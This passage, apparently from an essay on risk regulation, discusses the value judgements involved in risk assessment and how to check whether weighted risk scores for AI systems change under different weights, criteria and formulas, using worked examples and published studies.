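The division works cleanly only if assessors can do their job without making value judgements, and the 1983 committee doubted they could. One of its members was Paul Slovic, who later argued that risk is socially constructed. The committee identified 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment where assessors must choose a method, often without a definitive scientific answer. For example, they must decide whether to count benign tumours, only some of which become malignant.

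The choice can make a large difference. An earlier study used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. A regulator who relied on the highest estimate would allow 90 times as much of the chemical as one who relied on the lowest. It is a question of fact which model is right, but checking it directly would take millions of rats.

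The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It warned that assessors might choose cautious methods for chemicals their agency wanted to regulate and lenient ones for chemicals it didn't. To prevent this, it recommended written guidelines that would fix the methods in advance for all federal agencies, while leaving room for unusual evidence. It also wanted assessors to explain their choices in writing and outside scientists to review them.

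Guidelines make it harder to bend the method to suit a particular chemical, but someone still has to decide how cautious the guidelines should be. The 2010 paper compares a risk assessment with an example of good science and concludes that both involve values from outside science. If unelected assessors make those value judgements, the people affected may be unable to challenge them.

Some people dispute this conclusion, just as some dispute Rudner's argument about how much evidence is enough. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment and argues that its critics mistake a statistical test for scientific reasoning as a whole.

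Following Betz's advice, an assessor could report the results of all three models and let the manager choose. That is sensible for one choice, but the committee's 38 choices would produce about 275 billion combinations even if each had only two options. Assessors would have to select a few to report, and their selection could favour one policy over another.

### Combining analysis with deliberation

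The National Research Council returned to the subject in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which argued that a technically sound assessment can answer the wrong question. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency had finished a 2,000-page, $6 million reassessment of dioxin in 1994. Even a perfect estimate of how much cancer dioxin causes would give officials only part of what they need to decide whether to approve a waste incinerator, which releases many other chemicals. Residents might also ask why a town with several toxic sites should get another.

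The committee proposed combining analysis with deliberation. Analysis means answering factual questions with methods that other experts can repeat. In deliberation, people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade each other. Experts, officials and the people affected would deliberate from the beginning, when they could still influence which harms the experts study.

Decisions about risk can fail when they lack technical analysis or when the analysis leaves out people's concerns. In 1989 the US government agreed to clean up the nuclear weapons site at Hanford, Washington, by 2018, because thirty years seemed a reasonable time. The agreement set a deadline for removing tritium from the groundwater, although no technology could do it. In East Liverpool, Ohio, repeated studies of a hazardous-waste incinerator failed to win over its opponents. One of their worries was that the incinerator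 would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste, and the studies never considered this.

The committee was cautious about methods that reduce several kinds of harm to a single number, as many tier systems do. *Understanding Risk* points out that such methods contain value judgements, such as whether to give children extra protection or how to weigh natural habitats against economic activity. But these methods can help people see which decisions follow from which values. The committee therefore wanted the people affected to agree beforehand on whether to use such a method, and to be able to demand that analysts vary it.

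Deliberation takes time and money, and people who profit from delay can demand more of it. The committee also admitted in *Understanding Risk* that there was little systematic knowledge about which kinds of public participation work. It didn't want full deliberation over every decision, and accepted that agencies could handle routine cases with a procedure that people had already deliberated about. An AI regulator with thousands of systems to sort would likewise need to debate the rule properly and then apply it quickly.

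### Objectivity after the values are stated

Hermansson argues that an assessment that still contains value judgements fails to be objective only if objectivity requires analysis to be value-free, dispassionate and impartial. Feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know, offers an interpretation of objectivity that depends more on context. Hermansson accepts that people can describe any risk in several ways, and that their descriptions involve values and emotions, but doesn't think this is a reason to give up the ideal of objectivity.

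The case is easier to accept if objectivity comes in degrees. *Objectivity in science and law* finds this view in recent philosophy of science, along with the idea that objective claims can be mistaken. On this view, an assessor who publishes the weights behind a score and corrects errors that critics find is more objective than one who hides the weights, even though both have used values.

Under a more definite, conditional standard, a tier can be right or wrong once somebody has stated the criteria, weights, scoring rules and cut-off. The offside rule in football is similar. People invented it and have changed it several times, but a referee can still be wrong about whether a player was offside. An auditor can likewise check the claim that a system is high-risk under particular weights and a particular cut-off, even though calling it high-risk without specifying them may express a contested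 value judgement.

Conditional objectivity requires more than agreement between assessors, because two assessors who make the same arithmetic mistake will agree on the wrong tier. It also separates the facts from the values in a tier, as Hansson recommends for any statement about risk.

The standard may not give a single right answer if the rule contains a vague term such as "significant". A tier can also be correct under a bad rule. If the scoring rules ignored harm to prisoners, software that wrongly lengthened their sentences could correctly fall in the low tier. Critics of that tier would have to challenge the rule, because the calculation would be correct.

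### Finding the tiers that depend on weights

People who disagree about values may still agree about most tiers. A simple way to find out is to vary the weights across the range people defend and see which tiers change.

Suppose a regulator scores three systems from 1 to 10 on severity, irreversibility and power imbalance. A high score for irreversibility means the harm is hard to undo.

| System | Severity | Irreversibility | Power imbalance |
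| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, which decides who gets an intensive-care bed | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Y, which monitors warehouse workers in a town with one large employer | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Z, which recommends music | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The regulator multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

Risk score = (s × severity) + (i × irreversibility) + (p × power imbalance)

The weights s, i and p add up to 1, so the result is a weighted mean. A system is high-risk if it scores 6 or more. Four sets of weights give these results:

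| Weights | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 8.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Severity 60%, others 20% each | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Irreversibility 60%, others 20% each | 8.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Power imbalance 60%, others 20% each | 8.4 | 6.8 | 1.8 |

X is high-risk and Z is not, whatever the weights. A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so X scores at least 8 and Z scores at most 2. People can therefore disagree completely about the three weights and still classify X and Z the same way.

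Y is different because it has scores on both sides of the cut-off. If severity and irreversibility share the remaining weight equally, Y becomes high-risk when power imbalance counts for about 45%. This threshold falls to 40% if severity gets all the remaining weight and rises to 50% if irreversibility does. Y is therefore never high-risk when power imbalance counts for less than 40% and always high-risk when it counts for 50% or more.

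This greatly narrows the dispute. If employers want power to count for 20% and unions want 60%, they disagree about Y's tier, and measuring the weights further won't settle it. If everyone's preferred weight for power is between 20% and 35%, they all agree that Y isn't high-risk and don't need to resolve their disagreement about values.

Someone has to decide whose weights to include. A regulator who asks only employers will probably find fewer tiers that depend on values than one who also asks warehouse workers. Including every possible set of weights isn't a good solution either. Y is high-risk under 30% of all possible sets, but this doesn't mean it has a 30% chance of being high-risk, because sets that nobody would defend, such as one that gives irreversibility 99% of the weight, count as much as any others.

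### What the test holds fixed

The test varies only the weights. It keeps the same criteria, scores and cut-off, and each of these could be wrong or contested.

To vary the scores, the regulator can ask several assessors to rate each system independently, then repeat the test with their lowest and highest ratings. With equal weights, Y would become high-risk if its severity were 5 and its irreversibility 4. X would stay high-risk with every score a point lower, and Z would stay below the cut-off with every score a point higher. Better evidence, such as how many workers could find another job nearby, could narrow the range of ratings for Y. But the scores can also contain value judgements, because somebody has decided that a 9 for power imbalance is comparable to a 9 for severity.

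With equal weights, Y is high-risk at a cut-off of 5 but not at 6. X is high-risk under any weights if the cut-off is 8 or lower, and Z is never high-risk if the cut-off is above 2.

Changing the criteria can have a larger effect. Without the power imbalance criterion, Y can't score more than 4, so its place in the high tier depends entirely on the decision to count power. Adding the number of people affected as a criterion could even move Z, the music service, into the high tier. If Z has hundreds of millions of users and scores 10 on that criterion, it becomes high-risk once the criterion gets at least 52% of the weight and the other three share the rest equally. Few people would defend that weight, but it is no longer true that Z stays out of the high tier under any weights.

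The formula is also a choice. Liu and colleagues let a single top score decide an agent's tier. A similar rule that classed any system with a score of 9 as high-risk would put Y in the high tier without using weights. Another option is the geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results instead of adding weighted scores. Low scores then pull the result down further, so Y would need a weight of about 58% on power imbalance to reach 6, instead of 45%.

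The choice of formula can matter in practice. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks countries rather than AI systems, but in its sensitivity analysis, using geometric instead of ordinary averages affected the ranking more than any other modelling choice, particularly when combined with equal weights.

### Tests on real rankings

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to AI harms, ranking types of harm using 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. It bases severity on who was harmed, and puts groups such as users, workers and vulnerable people in order without specifying how far apart they are. A type of harm ranks higher if more of its victims belong to groups near the top of that order. Political and physical harms ranked highest.

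Vei and colleagues then changed the order of the groups and found that the ranking of harms remained stable. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on the contested judgement of whose suffering is worse. But they didn't vary their method of measuring severity by the group affected, which counts a worker's death the same as a worker's bruise.

The AI Harmonics test ranks harms and doesn't assign tiers to systems. A closer match to the example of X, Y and Z comes from outside AI. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) sorts apps into low, medium and high tiers according to mismatches between their privacy policies and their data safety disclosures. A weight of 0.6 sets the balance between data sharing and data collection. The paper tries three other weights with the same cut-offs:

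| Weight | Apps that change tier | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (the paper's choice) | None | 1.3% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
| 0.4 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 52.0% | 46.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 1.4% | 47.6% | 51.0% |

Most apps, like X and Z, have a tier that doesn't depend on the weight. But at a weight of 0.4, more than 9% of apps change tiers, although the low tier shrinks by less than three percentage points. Some apps must therefore move up while others move down. A regulator who reported only the size of each tier would hide many of these changes from the providers and users they affect.

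Weights matter more in other cases. *Reliability-Aware CT-MRI Registration* (2026) rates how reliably software aligns two kinds of medical scan. Varying one weight between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual value made the share of results rated green range between 26% and 60%. Scoring systems therefore need to be tested for stability.

Designers of AI risk scores don't always test the weights. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) simulates how an AI system's risk score changes when the inputs are uncertain, but keeps the default weights. The simulation can therefore show how much the score depends on missing facts, but not how much it depends on contested values.

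*Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns AI agents to tiers with a formula that anyone can test by hand:

Risk score = α × (impact × autonomy) + (1 − α) × tool access

The weight α is 0.6. The highest possible score is 38, and an agent that scores below 40% of that (15.2) is in the lowest tier. One of the paper's examples, AG-17, can only read data but has 60 tools, so it gets the maximum of 20 for tool access. With an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20, or 9.2.

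The paper says this "correctly" puts AG-17 in the lowest tier, which is true under the stated rule. But if α were 0.4, AG-17 would score 12.8 and the highest possible score would fall to 32. The cut-off, at 40% of that maximum, would also be 12.8, so AG-17 would just reach the middle tier. If the regulator instead kept the cut-off at 15.2 points, AG-17 would stay in the lowest tier until α fell to about 0.27. Anyone testing the tiers with a fixed cut-off therefore has to specify whether it is a fixed number of points or a fixed share of the maximum.

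These tests can also help a regulator decide what to deliberate about. *CAPE* (2026) describes a system that ranks software vulnerabilities, and tests it on 30 cases by raising and lowering each weight by half. The typical ranking barely changed, but halving either the weight for how exploitable a flaw is or the weight for its "centrality" changed the order enough to fail the paper's stability standard in more than a third of cases. The paper concludes that these are the two weights worth setting carefully. An AI regulator could similarly find which weights and scores move systems between tiers, then ask the public about those weights and send inspectors to check those scores.
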